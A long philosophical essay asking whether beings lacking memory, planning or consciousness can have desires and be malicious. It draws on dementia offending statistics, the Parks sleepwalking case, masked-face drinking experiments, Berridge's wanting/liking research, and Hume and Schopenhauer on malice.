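Memory, planning, valuing and wanting can fail separately. A man who has forgotten that his wife is dead may look for her every afternoon, and he wants to find her as much as anyone could. Someone who can no longer plan may want tea and be unable to make it. Someone who no longer values anything may still want cake. Only a patient who neither seeks anything nor minds going without it has come close to losing desire altogether. We learn little about what a patient wants when someone calls the patient "mindless" because of poor memory or confused planning. These abilities also do not always fail in the same order. In the behavioural variant of frontotemporal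 dementia, which damages the front and sides of the brain, a patient may remember things fairly well but lose concern for other people.

### Offending in dementia

That loss of concern helps to explain why patients with frontotemporal dementia break the law so often. Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues (2015) searched the records of 2,397 patients at a memory clinic in San Francisco for criminal behaviour that had begun during the illness. In *Criminal minds in dementia* (2025), Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo combined 14 studies covering 236,360 people and averaged their rates for each disease.

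| Diagnosis | Liljegren and colleagues | Schroeter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia | 37.4% | 52.8% |
| Semantic variant, which first damages knowledge of meanings | 27.0% | 34.7% |
| Huntington's disease | 20.0% | 15.5% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 7.7% | 12.3% |

The higher figures include nonviolent acts, so they don't mean that half of all patients with the behavioural variant are violent. Schroeter and colleagues counted anything that harmed people or animals or damaged property, and also urinating or exposing oneself in public. Their studies included speeding and travelling without a ticket as well as assault. In the San Francisco study, 6.4% of patients with the behavioural variant had been violent, compared with 2% of those with Alzheimer's disease.

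The comparison could also be circular, because doctors diagnose the behavioural variant partly from socially inappropriate behaviour. A Swedish study, *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, reduces this worry. Among its 220 patients, whose diagnoses pathologists had confirmed by examining their brains, criminal behaviour was again more common in frontotemporal dementia than in Alzheimer's disease.

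The kinds of offence differ as well. According to *Criminal behavior in frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimerʼs disease*, a German review, patients with frontotemporal dementia commit a fairly wide range of offences, especially theft, traffic offences, sexual offences and violence. People with Alzheimer's disease mostly commit minor thefts and traffic offences because they can't cope with a situation. For example, they forget to pay a bill or cause an accident at a confusing junction. Cases like these plainly involve no hostile desire.

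Most thefts in frontotemporal dementia probably don't come from an unusual desire. A man who eats chocolates in a shop without paying may want chocolate no more than he used to, but care less about the shopkeeper or be less able to stop himself.

Violence is harder to interpret. A patient may hit a carer out of fear, or to get past her, or because he wants to hurt her. He may also have disliked her for years and restrained himself until he fell ill. In that case the desire would be his own, even if the disease explains why he acted on it. Rates of offending can't distinguish these possibilities because they only measure acts. Schroeter and colleagues found that patients offend more than the general population early in the disease, but less later on. That decline doesn't show that hostile desires fade, since by then patients are also less able to act and are usually supervised.

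### A killing during sleep

Deep sleep can also temporarily disable much of the cortex. Early on 24 May 1987, Kenneth Parks, a 23-year-old Canadian, drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's house. He killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law, then drove to a police station and told the officers he had killed two people. He said at his trial he had been sleepwalking. The jury acquitted him of murder, and the judge acquitted him of attempted murder. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittals in *R. v. Parks* (1992).

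The evidence suggests Parks had no hostile desire while he was awake. He was under great strain because he had gambled, stolen about $30,000 from his employer and lost his job. But his parents-in-law had supported him throughout, and his mother-in-law called him the "gentle giant". They had planned to have supper together that day to discuss his problems. One of the five doctors who testified for him said a sleepwalker could not carry out a plan he had made while awake.

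It is much harder to know what, if anything, Parks wanted during the attack. According to medical evidence that the prosecution did not contradict, he could not intend to do anything, understand what he was doing or stop himself. Frank Ervin, a neurologist and psychiatrist, testified that the cortex is "effectively in coma" during this stage of sleep. He said that older structures deep in the brain, which let animals move around and respond to things, control a sleepwalker's actions more or less by reflex.

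The rats and children without a cortex suggest that structures below it can support play, preferences and simple learned actions. If so, an inactive cortex doesn't prove that a person wants nothing. Ervin was also describing this stage of sleep in general, since nobody had recorded Parks's brain that night. Parks may have had some violent urge, but if he didn't understand that he was hurting anyone, it is hard to see how he could have wanted them to be hurt for its own sake.

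The court didn't have to answer this question, because Canadian criminal law punishes only voluntary acts. It had to decide whether sleepwalking was a "disease of the mind", which would have led to a verdict of insanity instead of an outright acquittal. Either verdict would have excused Parks without establishing what he wanted when he picked up the knife. On the evidence before it, the court held that sleepwalking was not a disease of the mind. In a similar English case, a man named Burgess hit a friend on the head with a video recorder after they had both fallen asleep watching a video. That court heard different medical evidence and treated his condition as insanity. Spitz and Grant (1993), in *R. v. Parks*, complain that the Canadian judges did not make clear how to tell the two kinds of case apart.

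## Whether desire requires consciousness

If Kenneth Parks wanted anything while he was sleepwalking, he was probably not aware of wanting it. People who are awake also have desires they aren't aware of. But Parks was a conscious being who happened to be asleep. It is harder to say whether something that is never conscious, such as a philosophical zombie, could want anything.

### Why a desire might need a conscious subject

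In the early 1990s the philosopher John Searle argued for what he called the Connection Principle, which holds that a mental state can be unconscious only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. His argument starts from the fact that people want things under one description and not another. For example, someone who knows no chemistry can want water without wanting H2O. But water is H2O, so a person who wants one and a person who wants the other may go to the same tap. Searle thought that no facts about behaviour or brain cells could fully settle which of the two a person wants. In his view, that depends on how the person would think of the thing if the desire became conscious. He concluded that an unconscious desire is a feature of the brain that can produce a conscious one, and that a being that could never be conscious has no desires.

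Behaviour can distinguish a desire for water from a desire for H2O better than Searle's argument suggests. Someone who wants water but knows no chemistry will walk past a bottle labelled "H2O". Searle would answer that such behaviour is only evidence of what the person wants, and would always fit other interpretations too. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that consciousness would distinguish the desires any better.

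Galen Strawson reaches a similar conclusion more directly in *Mental Reality*, arguing that nothing means anything unless it means something *to* someone. On a planet without experience, scratches on a rock might match the shape of the coast, but they wouldn't be about the coast. Strawson thinks the inner states of anything without experience also aren't about anything, however well they guide its movements. A desire has to be for something, so a being without experience would have no desires.

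But the scratches on the rock do nothing, whereas a rat's representation of food pellets helps explain its behavior. When a rat stops pressing a lever because it has come to dislike the pellets, something in the rat seems to stand for the pellets. This explanation would work just as well if rats felt nothing. Strawson can reply that the rat's machinery would then only behave *as if* it were about pellets, but he would need to say what experience adds. One common suggestion is that experience makes definite what a state is about. Stich's dog Fido is a problem for that suggestion, because he is presumably conscious and it is still not definite whether he wants a bone or anything that smells and chews like one.

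### The argument from pleasure

These two arguments apply to every mental state that is about something, but Smithies offers one specific to desire. If desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when imagining it, and pleasure is a conscious feeling, then a being that can't feel anything can't have desires.

One argument for this theory is that it explains how people know what they want. To find out whether you want another glass of wine, you can imagine having one and notice how you feel about it. You don't have to see whether you reach for the bottle, as you would with somebody else. Smithies thinks action-based theories can't easily explain this, because they always leave a gap between how you feel and what you are disposed to do. But the argument shows at most how conscious beings know their own desires, and a rat might want a pellet without knowing that it does.

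Smithies also argues from the idea that desires give us reasons to act. Someone who prefers gin to vodka has some reason to order gin, even if there is a better reason not to, such as evidence that it contains petrol. Radioman, who turns on every radio he sees, has no reason at all to do so, although it would do no harm. If every intrinsic desire gives its owner a reason to act, Radioman's urge is not a desire. According to Smithies, he would have a reason if he took pleasure in the thought of the radios being on.

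Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon and Derek Parfit, deny that desires provide reasons in this way. Cruel desires make their position easier to accept. Suppose a man would love to see a stranger fall downstairs. Smithies can say that his desire gives him a reason to push her, but that much stronger reasons outweigh it. Others will say that it gives him no reason, but they can still accept that he wants her to fall.

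A third argument adapts David Lewis's example of a madman whose pain feels just like ours but has very different causes and effects. In Smithies's version, the pain makes the madman try to prolong it, so he keeps his hand over a flame even though he hates the sensation. Smithies thinks the madman wants the pain to stop, although nothing in him is disposed to stop it. Many people will agree, and if they are right, some desires consist in feelings, though it doesn't follow that all do.

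The theory requires more than consciousness for desire. Smithies accepts that a simple creature might feel pleasure and displeasure but be unable to imagine things being otherwise. Such a creature would have likes and dislikes but no desires.

Smithies's argument rules out desire in beings without consciousness only if all pleasure is felt, which Carruthers denies. On Carruthers's view, pleasure represents how good something is for the creature. When a person considers doing something, valuation systems in the brain respond to the imagined outcome with some degree of pleasure, which helps the person decide.

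### Desires that nobody is feeling

Most philosophers think desire doesn't require consciousness. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, gives the examples of wanting a holiday in the Seychelles and wanting to finish a series of novels. Someone may have these desires for years but think about them only now and then. Philosophers call them standing desires, and it seems natural to say the person has them all along, even while asleep.

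Standing desires show that a person can want something without feeling the desire at the time, but not that a being without any consciousness could want something. Searle can say that the desire for a holiday could become conscious at any moment, and Smithies can say that it consists in being disposed to enjoy the thought of the beach.

On Timothy Schroeder's theory, a desire need never have any connection with feeling. If desire consists in using representations to drive reward-based learning, a desire can exist without being felt. Action-based theories also imply that desires can be unfelt. If Nora wants tea and believes it is in the kitchen, her desire and belief explain why she goes there, and the explanation doesn't seem to need a feeling of longing as well.

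### Two senses of "want"

Perhaps the two sides mean different things by "desire". Mogensen, drawing on the philosophers L. W. Sumner and Chris Heathwood, distinguishes *behavioural desire*, which is being motivated to bring something about for whatever reason, from *attitudinal desire*, which is finding it attractive. When President George H. W. Bush agreed to some of his opponents' demands in order to reduce the deficit, he said, "I didn't want to, but felt I had to". He had a behavioural desire to agree, since he was motivated to do it and did, but he had no attitudinal desire to, since the prospect didn't appeal to him.

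Behavioural and attitudinal desires can also conflict within one person. In an example of Heathwood's, someone leaves the last slice of pizza because taking it would be rude. This person has a behavioural desire not to take the slice and an attitudinal desire to eat it. Heathwood, whose own interest is in well-being, thinks the person makes a small sacrifice, and that we can say so only if satisfying a merely behavioural desire doesn't make one better off.

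Behavioural desire plausibly requires no consciousness, unless Searle or Strawson is right that nothing unconscious can be about anything. Mogensen proposes that attitudinal desire involves a disposition to some positive affect towards the thing desired, such as joy, contentment or awe, and that aversion involves a disposition to negative affect. Eden Lin thinks attitudinal desire requires consciousness, because finding something attractive partly consists in feeling a certain way about it. Mogensen replies that affect may be unconscious.

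One of Mogensen's examples is a driver whose car is out of control. The driver concentrates entirely on not crashing, and discovers only when the car stops that their fingernails have dug into the steering wheel. If people are conscious only of what they attend to, the driver's fear was unconscious. But that theory is controversial, and the driver may instead have felt terrified throughout and been too busy to notice.

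Theories of emotion can support the same conclusion. According to the philosopher Jesse Prinz, an emotion registers changes in the body, such as a racing heart, and so tracks something that matters to the creature, such as danger or loss. Neither function obviously requires consciousness. If Prinz's theory were established, this would settle the matter, but those who think emotions are essentially felt will see it as a theory of what causes emotions.

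### Hidden faces and thirsty students

Psychologists have tried to produce unconscious affect in the laboratory. In *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) first asked 39 students how thirsty they were. The students then judged whether each of a series of neutral faces was male or female. Just before each of these faces, another face appeared for 16 milliseconds. All eight hidden faces were happy for some students, angry for others, and neutral for the rest.

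Next, half the students poured and drank as much of a lemon-lime drink as they liked and then rated their mood. The other half rated their mood first. In a later test, students were shown two faces and asked which one had just flashed up. They were right 51.6% of the time, about what guessing would produce. The figures below are the researchers' estimates for students who were much thirstier than average.

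| | Angry faces | Neutral faces | Happy faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount poured | 37 ml | 58 ml | 79 ml |
| Amount drunk | 12 ml | 29 ml | 46 ml |
| Mood, from −5 to 5 | 2.34 | 2.02 | 1.70 |

Thirsty students drank nearly four times as much after happy faces as after angry ones, but they didn't report feeling any better. Their mood was slightly worse, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The faces had no significant effect on students who weren't thirsty. There was also no significant effect when the experimenters repeated the procedure and showed each student the other expression, perhaps because the students had got used to the faces.

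In a second experiment, 29 other students took a single sip and then rated the drink. Thirsty students wanted about half a cup more after happy faces, but only a sip or two more after angry ones. Those who rated the drink straight away would also have paid 38 cents for a can after happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones. Yet the faces didn't change how delicious the students found the drink, or how they rated themselves on 20 mood words, such as "excited" and "irritable".

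Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018), in *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, repeated the drinking experiment with 50 students. Some saw the emotional faces for 10 milliseconds and others for 200, which is long enough to see clearly. As before, thirsty students drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, and the faces had no significant effect on mood. The researchers found no significant difference between hidden and visible faces and analysed them together, so the study is weaker evidence about hidden faces alone. It also came from the same laboratory as the earlier experiment, and a more detailed set of mood ratings was lost. Winkielman and Gogolushko call the conclusion that feelings didn't change "very tentative".

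One objection is that the students did feel something, but too faintly or briefly to report it. Winkielman and colleagues reply that the reactions can't have been weak, because they had such a large effect on drinking. This reply isn't convincing, since even a slight feeling could change how much a thirsty person drinks when there is a jug in front of them. It would help to know whether people can report strong reactions to hidden pictures. *Emotions Represent Evaluative Properties Unconsciously* describes an experiment in which Arne Öhman and Joaquim Soares showed people hidden pictures of snakes and spiders. These people reported feeling worse and more aroused than people shown hidden pictures of flowers and mushrooms. So people can report a reaction to a hidden picture, but perhaps only when the picture is as alarming as a snake.

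The faces may also have been visible to some participants. Tsikandilakis, Bali and colleagues (2026), in *Remaking “The Unconscious” Paradigm, Act I*, criticise the usual practice of showing everyone a picture for about 17 milliseconds and assuming that nobody sees it. They adjusted the time for each person until that person could do no better than guess. Emotional faces then had no effect on sweating, heart rate, facial expression or what people said they felt, and the statistical analysis gave positive evidence that there was no effect. The study did not measure how much thirsty people drink, but its result makes it harder to trust experiments that used one exposure time for everybody.

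Affect is unconscious if the reaction is unfelt, even when the face that caused it is visible. People might see a smile clearly without noticing that it has affected them. But if the students did glimpse the faces, there is a simpler explanation. Zhang and Winkielman (2026), in *How do Faces Influence Behavior?*, observe that a dinner guest may try a strange drink because the host's smile signals that it is all right. The smile then gives the guest information, as a thumbs-up would, and need not produce any affect. Against this explanation, Winkielman and colleagues point out that the effect depended on thirst and not on hunger, and that only some of the ratings of the drink changed.

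Even if the faces were invisible and the students felt nothing, it isn't clear that the faces produced *affect*. They changed how much the students drank and how much more they wanted, as we would expect from a change in behavioural desire. Mogensen's argument requires that the faces made the drink more attractive without the students feeling it. The experiments are compatible with that but don't show it.

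### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who co-wrote the drinking study, is better known for separating motivation from pleasure in rats. He calls them "wanting" and "liking", in quotation marks because he doesn't assume that either is conscious. Smithies describes the main findings. When experimenters raised the rats' dopamine levels with amphetamine, the rats ran faster towards sugary food but licked their lips no more often when they ate it. They could even be motivated to eat food that made them wipe their mouths and shake their heads, which are signs of disgust in rats. When experimenters depleted the rats' dopamine, the rats took little interest in food and could starve unless somebody fed them, but they still showed the usual signs of pleasure when sugar was in their mouths.

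People can also want something without consciously enjoying it. Zhang and Winkielman mention that drug cues can attract an addict's attention and draw them towards the drug without giving them any conscious pleasure. Danny, the infected bridegroom in *Zombie Honeymoon*, might be like this if he no longer enjoys eating people.

The amphetamine rats may have had behavioural desires without attitudinal ones, but lip-licking doesn't show that they did. It measures how a rat reacts to food in its mouth, whereas finding food attractive is a reaction to the prospect of it, and a rat could look forward to a food and then find it disgusting. Smithies thinks it more likely that the rats took no pleasure in the prospect either. On this view they were, like Radioman, driven to eat something they didn't desire, whereas an action-based theory implies that they did desire it.

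The experiments show that motivation can rise or fall without a matching change in pleasure, so a creature's efforts to get something are not reliable evidence that the creature enjoys it. They do not show that desire can occur without consciousness, because a rat that gets no pleasure from food may still feel a strong urge to reach it.

Berridge and Winkielman (2003), in *What is an unconscious emotion*, argue that "liking" can be unconscious too. The decerebrate rats described earlier lend this some support, since they lick their paws at the taste of sugar with no working forebrain. So does Zhang and Winkielman's report that drugs that reduce the feeling of fear often leave basic defensive reactions intact, while drugs that suppress those reactions have little effect on the feeling. Some psychologists therefore call the unfelt reactions "defence reactions" rather than fear. The dispute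 is partly about words, but it matters for attitudinal desire. If affect is whatever organises a creature's body and behaviour around what is good or bad for it, some affect is very probably unconscious. But if affect has to be positive or negative *for* the creature, as enjoyment is, the experiments haven't shown that any of it is unconscious.

### Zombies, robots, Vulcans and corporations

A philosophical zombie that poisons its rich uncle has a behavioural desire for his death, because it functions exactly as a person would. If it would have put the poison away on learning that he had left his money to a museum, it wanted his death only as a means to the inheritance. If it would have poisoned him anyway, with nothing else to gain, it seems to have wanted his death for its own sake. We could discover which motive it had without knowing whether it feels anything. So the difference between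 an intrinsic and an instrumental motive doesn't seem to depend on consciousness, although Searle, Strawson and Smithies would say that the zombie has no motives of either kind.

Whether the zombie also has attitudinal desires depends on which theory of affect is correct. Its heart pounds as it stirs the tea, and some state in its brain registers the pounding. That may be enough for fear or excitement on Prinz's theory, but not on Smithies's, because the zombie takes no pleasure in the thought of the funeral.

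Shelly Kagan gives a similar but more moving case. He imagines a distant planet of robots that make art, have friends and raise families but, according to our best science, are not conscious. A scientist captures a young robot to dissect it. Its mother begs for its life and says angrily that nobody has the right to treat her child as a thing. Kagan thinks it would obviously be wrong to dissect it, because the robots have preferences that guide what they do. Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong, but thinks we are responding to the robots' apparent emotions rather than to their preferences. Corporations also have preferences, he argues, and nobody minds in the same way when one is broken up.

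The mother seems to have a motive that isn't selfish. If she would happily accept a replacement of the same model, we might conclude that she only wanted to have a child. If she refuses the replacement and keeps pleading for this one, it is hard to describe her behavior without saying that she wants *it* to live. But the story may not be a fair test of whether such a desire requires consciousness. Kagan tells us that she pleads "desperately", and it is hard to imagine her as desperate but feeling nothing. For this reason, Mogensen accepts that we should be cautious about our intuitions here.

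David Chalmers imagines Vulcans, named after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*, who are conscious but have no pleasure, pain or other affect. He thinks they could still want to advance science, help others or start a family. A Vulcan doctor might work all night to save a patient without being glad if she lived or sorry if she died.

Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, denies that the doctor wants to save anyone. On this view, she is a more complicated Radioman, and no added complexity would turn Radioman's urge into a desire. Smithies can still explain the doctor's conduct, because people sometimes do things only because they believe they should. This explanation suits a doctor on duty, but it is less natural for a Vulcan who sets out to start a family and doesn't think she ought to. We would ordinarily say that she wants children, and it would be odd to withdraw this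 on learning that she won't enjoy them.

Smithies also argues that if Vulcans have desires because of what motivates them, zombies have desires too, since the same things could motivate a zombie. Searle could reply that Vulcans want things and zombies don't, because Vulcans are conscious and their goals can enter their conscious thoughts. Strawson is less likely to say this, because he thinks nothing incapable of all affect could consciously desire anything. He imagined beings much like Vulcans, the Aldebaranians, whose states only function like desires.

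A being can be conscious without wanting anything, however. Smithies imagines the Blob, a creature that drifts along the ocean floor, sees red things and thinks "That is red", but doesn't care whether it sees them or goes on living. The Vulcan doctor, unlike the Blob, has goals, and a zombie could have the same goals.

Corporations have goals without having feelings of their own. People say that a company wants to enter the Chinese market, and Mogensen cites evidence that they mean this literally. A company's aims can also differ from those of most of the people who run it, as Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued, which counts against the objection that only the people in the company want anything. Suppose three directors must decide whether to start a price war against a smaller rival. The company's rule is to start one if a majority thinks the rival is a threat and a majority thinks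 the company can afford it.

| | Is the rival a threat? | Can we afford a price war? | Should we start one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the rule, the company starts a price war that two of its three directors oppose. It then cuts prices, watches the rival's sales and cuts prices again if the rival survives. This is a behavioural desire to drive the rival out, and it belongs to the company more than to the directors. It is also an attitudinal desire only if the company can have affect of its own.

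The company's motive is probably instrumental, since it would leave the rival alone if the price war stopped serving its interests. It could in principle have a rule requiring it to ruin the rival whatever the consequences, which would make the rival's ruin one of its basic aims. But if a real company kept undercutting a rival at a loss for years, people would probably suspect a director of holding a grudge before they attributed one to the company.

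## What malice is and what a mind needs for it

Malice, in the strict sense, is an intrinsic desire for another to come to harm. Harm here means anything that leaves someone worse off, such as pain, death, poverty or disgrace. A director who starts a price war partly to win customers and partly because she wants her rival ruined for its own sake is malicious, even if the price war is profitable.

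Malice in this sense is a desire, not an act, so people can be malicious without hurting anyone and can do terrible harm without malice. The nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer relied on this distinction. Hassan (2025), in *The Poison in the Snake's Fang*, explains that Schopenhauer traced moral conduct to three motives: compassion, which aims at another's well-being; egoism, which aims at one's own; and malice, which aims at another's misfortune. An egoist might ruin somebody for a trivial gain, but only as a means to that gain. Hassan illustrates the difference with the film *Reservoir Dogs*, in which two robbers are ready to shoot anyone who stands between them and the door. Their colleague Mr. Blonde tortures a captured policeman for amusement and tells him that he isn't after information.

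### Other reasons for doing harm

Aggression is behaviour that many different motives can produce. A goose that bites a walker near its nest is aggressive, but it would presumably be satisfied if the walker went away. Predation is killing for food. A fox that kills a rabbit would usually be just as well fed by one that was already dead.

Indifference is the absence of a desire that most people have. Suppose a factory owner dumps solvent in a river because proper disposal is expensive, even though she knows that children swim downstream. If the solvent turned out to be harmless, she would be neither relieved nor disappointed, whereas a malicious owner would be disappointed.

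Cruelty overlaps with malice. Schopenhauer used "cruelty" to mean extreme malice, but people also call a farmer cruel for keeping hens in tiny cages when he only wants cheap eggs. Spite, in the psychological sense, involves harming someone in a way that also harms oneself, as when a man cuts down his own apple tree to deprive his neighbour of its shade. His willingness to lose the tree suggests that he isn't after money, but it doesn't prove malice, since he may want to teach his neighbour not to cross him again.

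Revenge is harder to classify. Suppose a woman wants the man who crippled her brother to suffer for it. If a sincere apology would satisfy her, she probably wants him to admit what he did. If only his suffering would satisfy her, and she wants it for no further purpose, she is malicious by the strict definition, however good her reasons for hating him. According to Hassan, Schopenhauer's later writing treats revenge as a mixture of malice and wounded pride.

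To tell these motives apart, one can ask what the person would want if the harm could be separated from its other effects. Hassan applies this to Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which participants gave what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks to a "learner" in another room. If an egoist and a malicious person both obey, then find out afterwards that the learner was an actor who felt nothing, the egoist won't care but the malicious person will be disappointed. Because they behaved the same way, an observer who saw only the experiment could not have known which was malicious.

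### Why wanting flesh is not malice

The same question can be asked about a film zombie, and it gives a better argument than the claim that zombies are too mindless to want anything:

1. A desire is malicious only if it is a desire for another's harm, and not just for something that involves harm.
2. A zombie's hunger is a desire for flesh.
3. Therefore a zombie's hunger is not malicious.

This argument depends on what the zombie wants, not on how clever it is. A zombie that planned its ambushes for weeks would be more dangerous than the usual kind, but no more malicious if it only wanted a meal.

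A zombie can want to eat someone's brain without wanting to harm them, even though eating the brain is what harms them. Similarly, a toddler who pulls a leg off a beetle to see whether it comes off has done exactly what he wanted, and doing it harmed the beetle, but he may still be upset to learn that it hurt. Suppose that people's brains grew back overnight and that they felt nothing while being eaten. A zombie that was only hungry would be as keen as ever, so one that lost its appetite on discovering this would have wanted more than food.

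The argument shows that a zombie's hunger isn't malicious, but the zombie may have other desires that could be. Some zombies might bite people and leave the bodies uneaten, which hunger would not explain. To show that no zombie could be malicious, we have to show that zombies can't want harm as such, and that requires knowing what wanting harm as such involves.

### What a malicious being has to represent

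Malice seems to have two requirements:

- The being represents another as something that can be harmed.
- It wants that harm for its own sake.

Because of the first requirement, a malicious person, like a kind one, is interested in how other people feel. Florence Nightingale and the emperor Caligula both had this interest, though she wanted to relieve suffering and he wanted to cause it. An egoist, as Hassan explains, instead treats other people as tools, obstacles or "background clutter". Hassan concludes that malice involves some cognitive empathy, the ability to recognise what another is experiencing, whether or not one sympathises.

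The victim of malice doesn't actually have to be able to suffer. The learner in Milgram's experiments only pretended to be shocked, but a malicious participant still wanted to hurt him. A man who kicks his car and hopes it hurts may be briefly malicious, if he really thinks the car can suffer.

It is less clear how sophisticated the representation has to be. Suppose a small boy pinches his sister and she cries. If he would be just as happy with a doll that cried when he squeezed it, he wanted the noise. If he loses interest when he sees that she is only pretending, and pinches harder until the tears are real, he seems to have wanted her to be upset. He needs some way of telling real distress from fake crying, but he doesn't seem to need the word "harm" or a theory of other minds.

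### Hume on malice in animals

David Hume calls envy and malice "very remarkable in animals" in *Of the love and hatred of animals*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He thinks they are perhaps more common than pity because they require less thought and imagination. His best evidence that animals recognise one another's pain comes from play. Lions play with their paws and dogs with their teeth, just as they fight, but they carefully avoid hurting their companions even when they have no retaliation to fear.

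This is weaker evidence than Hume supposed. A dog might stop biting when its playmate yelps because yelps inhibit biting, without representing the other dog's pain. Hume also observes that anyone who beats an animal will earn its ill will. But the beating provokes that ill will, and Hume defines malice in *Of malice and envy* as "the unprovok'd desire of producing evil to another". The beaten animal is therefore not malicious by his own definition, and he gives no example of an animal that is.

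In the rest of his definition, Hume says the purpose of malice is to enjoy comparing oneself with the victim. He observes that the same water feels hot to a cold hand and cold to a hot one, and he thinks people judge their own happiness in a similar way. Another person's misery makes their own life seem better, which produces malice, and another person's happiness makes it seem worse, which produces envy. The comparison has to be natural, which is why a common soldier envies his sergeant more than his general.

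On Hume's theory, the comparison behind malice need not involve reasoning, just as water can feel hot to a cold hand without any calculation. Animals might therefore be capable of malice, even though Hume thinks they get little pleasure or pain from imagination. If a dog's dinner seems better to it when another dog has none, that might be enough for the kind of malice Hume has in mind.

Hume's malicious person doesn't have malice in the strict sense, because they want the harm as a means to a pleasant contrast with their own situation. Hume points out that people who are now content can get the same kind of pleasure by remembering their own past pains. Someone who would be equally happy to remember an old toothache doesn't want anybody else to suffer for its own sake. Schopenhauer noticed the difference too. He quotes the Roman poet Lucretius on the joy of watching from the shore as a ship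 struggles in a storm, which comes from knowing that one is safe and not from liking the sailors' distress. Schopenhauer still thought this pleasure was very close to malice, and Hassan suggests that viewers of humiliating game shows may not know which of the two they are feeling.

Schopenhauer disagreed with Hume about animals, and claimed that no animal ever tortures merely to torture. Hassan replies that cat owners may doubt this. But a cat might play with a mouse the same way whether it wanted the mouse to suffer or just enjoyed chasing things that move, so its play doesn't show which is true. Experiments with apes offer a better test.

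### Whether malice requires pleasure

Hassan argues that Mr. Blonde, who enjoys torturing people, wouldn't enjoy the policeman's pain unless he already wanted him to be in pain. On this view, he isn't just an unusual kind of egoist who uses the policeman to get pleasure. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, used the same argument to defend kindness. People who enjoy helping others enjoy it because they already care about them, so the pleasure is a by-product of getting what they wanted.

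Butler's argument is not conclusive, because people sometimes enjoy things they never wanted. Marge didn't want frog legs, but she tried them out of politeness and loved them. Similarly, a person might discover by accident that he enjoys seeing others in pain, and then look for more of it. Most people would call him malicious even if he would gladly give it up for a pill that produced the same thrill, which seems to suggest that he wanted only the thrill. The pleasure-based theory of desire helps explain why, since it holds that wanting someone to suffer is the same thing as being disposed to take pleasure in their suffering. On this theory, the pill would give him another source of pleasure, but his willingness to take it wouldn't show that he had never wanted others to suffer.

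Schopenhauer's explanation of malice makes the problem worse. He thought malicious people are in torment themselves and try to relieve it by watching others suffer. The scholar Julian Young infers that malice, at least in Schopenhauer's main work, is a disguised form of egoism. Hassan prefers a reading in which malice develops over time. Someone in misery lashes out, finds that it helps, and does it again to feel better. At this stage he is an egoist. Eventually he wants the other person's suffering whether or not it soothes him, and then he is malicious. His misery still helps cause what he does, but relief is no longer his goal.

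Hassan admits that Schopenhauer never explains in detail how the change happens, and suggests that habit plays a part. This is plausible, since people who start saving money for what it buys sometimes become misers. It also means that a being might acquire malice without being born with it. Imagine a zombie whose body ached constantly, but less whenever it hurt someone. At first it would hurt people only for relief. If it continued after the ache had gone, it might have developed a taste for hurting people, or just a habit.

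If malice doesn't have to be for the sake of pleasure, perhaps it doesn't require pleasure at all. A man might work for years to disgrace a former friend and feel only tiredness when he succeeds. He wanted her disgrace as much as anyone could on an action-based theory of desire, but on a pleasure-based theory he wanted it only if he was at least disposed to enjoy the prospect. Malice seems to require consciousness only if desire does, or if malice must include felt hatred.

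### Ill will and knowing that harm is wrong

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder base their theory of moral character on intrinsic desires. As a review of their book *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, they take good will to be intrinsic desires for the right ends, conceived in the right way. Ill will is the opposite, an intrinsic desire for what is bad or wrong. People deserve praise for a good action only if they do it out of good will, and they are virtuous if they have a lot of good will and no ill will.

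Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire*, stress that an intrinsic desire affects feelings, attention and learning as well as action. Someone with ill will towards a colleague would tend to notice her weak points, remember which remarks hurt her, and get better at hurting her. If Schroeder is right that desires work through reward-based learning, the colleague's pain would act as a reward for the person who wishes her ill. Her pain can be a reward only for a being that can represent it, so the theory supports the first requirement for malice.

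Arpaly and Schroeder don't say which moral theory is correct. But if suffering is bad, wanting someone to suffer for its own sake is presumably a form of ill will, even in a person who has never thought of suffering as morally bad. The boy who wants his sister to be upset would have some ill will before he had any idea of right and wrong.

McGinn's *The Uniformity of Evil* sets a higher standard for evil. It argues that people destroy what is good because they understand that it is good, so evil requires "a certain intellectual attainment". Animals cause plenty of harm, but in McGinn's view they don't do so from evil motives. This may be right about evil, but malice seems to require less. To want your rival to lose her job because she loves it, you must know that the job is good *for her*. You don't have to think it would be wrong for her to lose it, and you may even think she deserves to.

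The philosopher Jason Baehr, whom Hassan cites, draws a related distinction between personal malevolence, which is opposition to another person's well-being, and impersonal malevolence, which is opposition to the good as such, like that of Satan in John Milton's *Paradise Lost*. Only the impersonal kind clearly requires an idea of good and evil. Whether anyone can fairly blame a malicious being that lacks this idea is a separate question.

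### Whether anyone can want harm as such

According to an old argument, nobody can be malicious in the strict sense. Thomas Aquinas, like Aristotle, held that whatever people want, they want because it seems good to them in some way, whether or not it is good. Philosophers call this the *guise of the good*. Bond's *On Desiring the Desirable* quotes Elizabeth Anscombe, who says that a person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good". If she is right, a person who wants another's harm must see something good about it, such as amusement or power. One might conclude that he wants the amusement or the power, and wants the harm only as a means.

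Milton's Satan looks like a counterexample, because he says "Evil be thou my Good". Anscombe thought that one could ask him what was good about evil. He might answer that obedience to God is slavish and inglorious, and that choosing evil keeps his will free. Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, complains that this makes for "a rather sappy Satan", because Anscombe's Satan is pursuing liberty and glory, which are good things. A Satan who came to think that evil was good would be "just another well-intentioned fool". Velleman thinks the real Satan wants evil while knowing that it isn't worth wanting.

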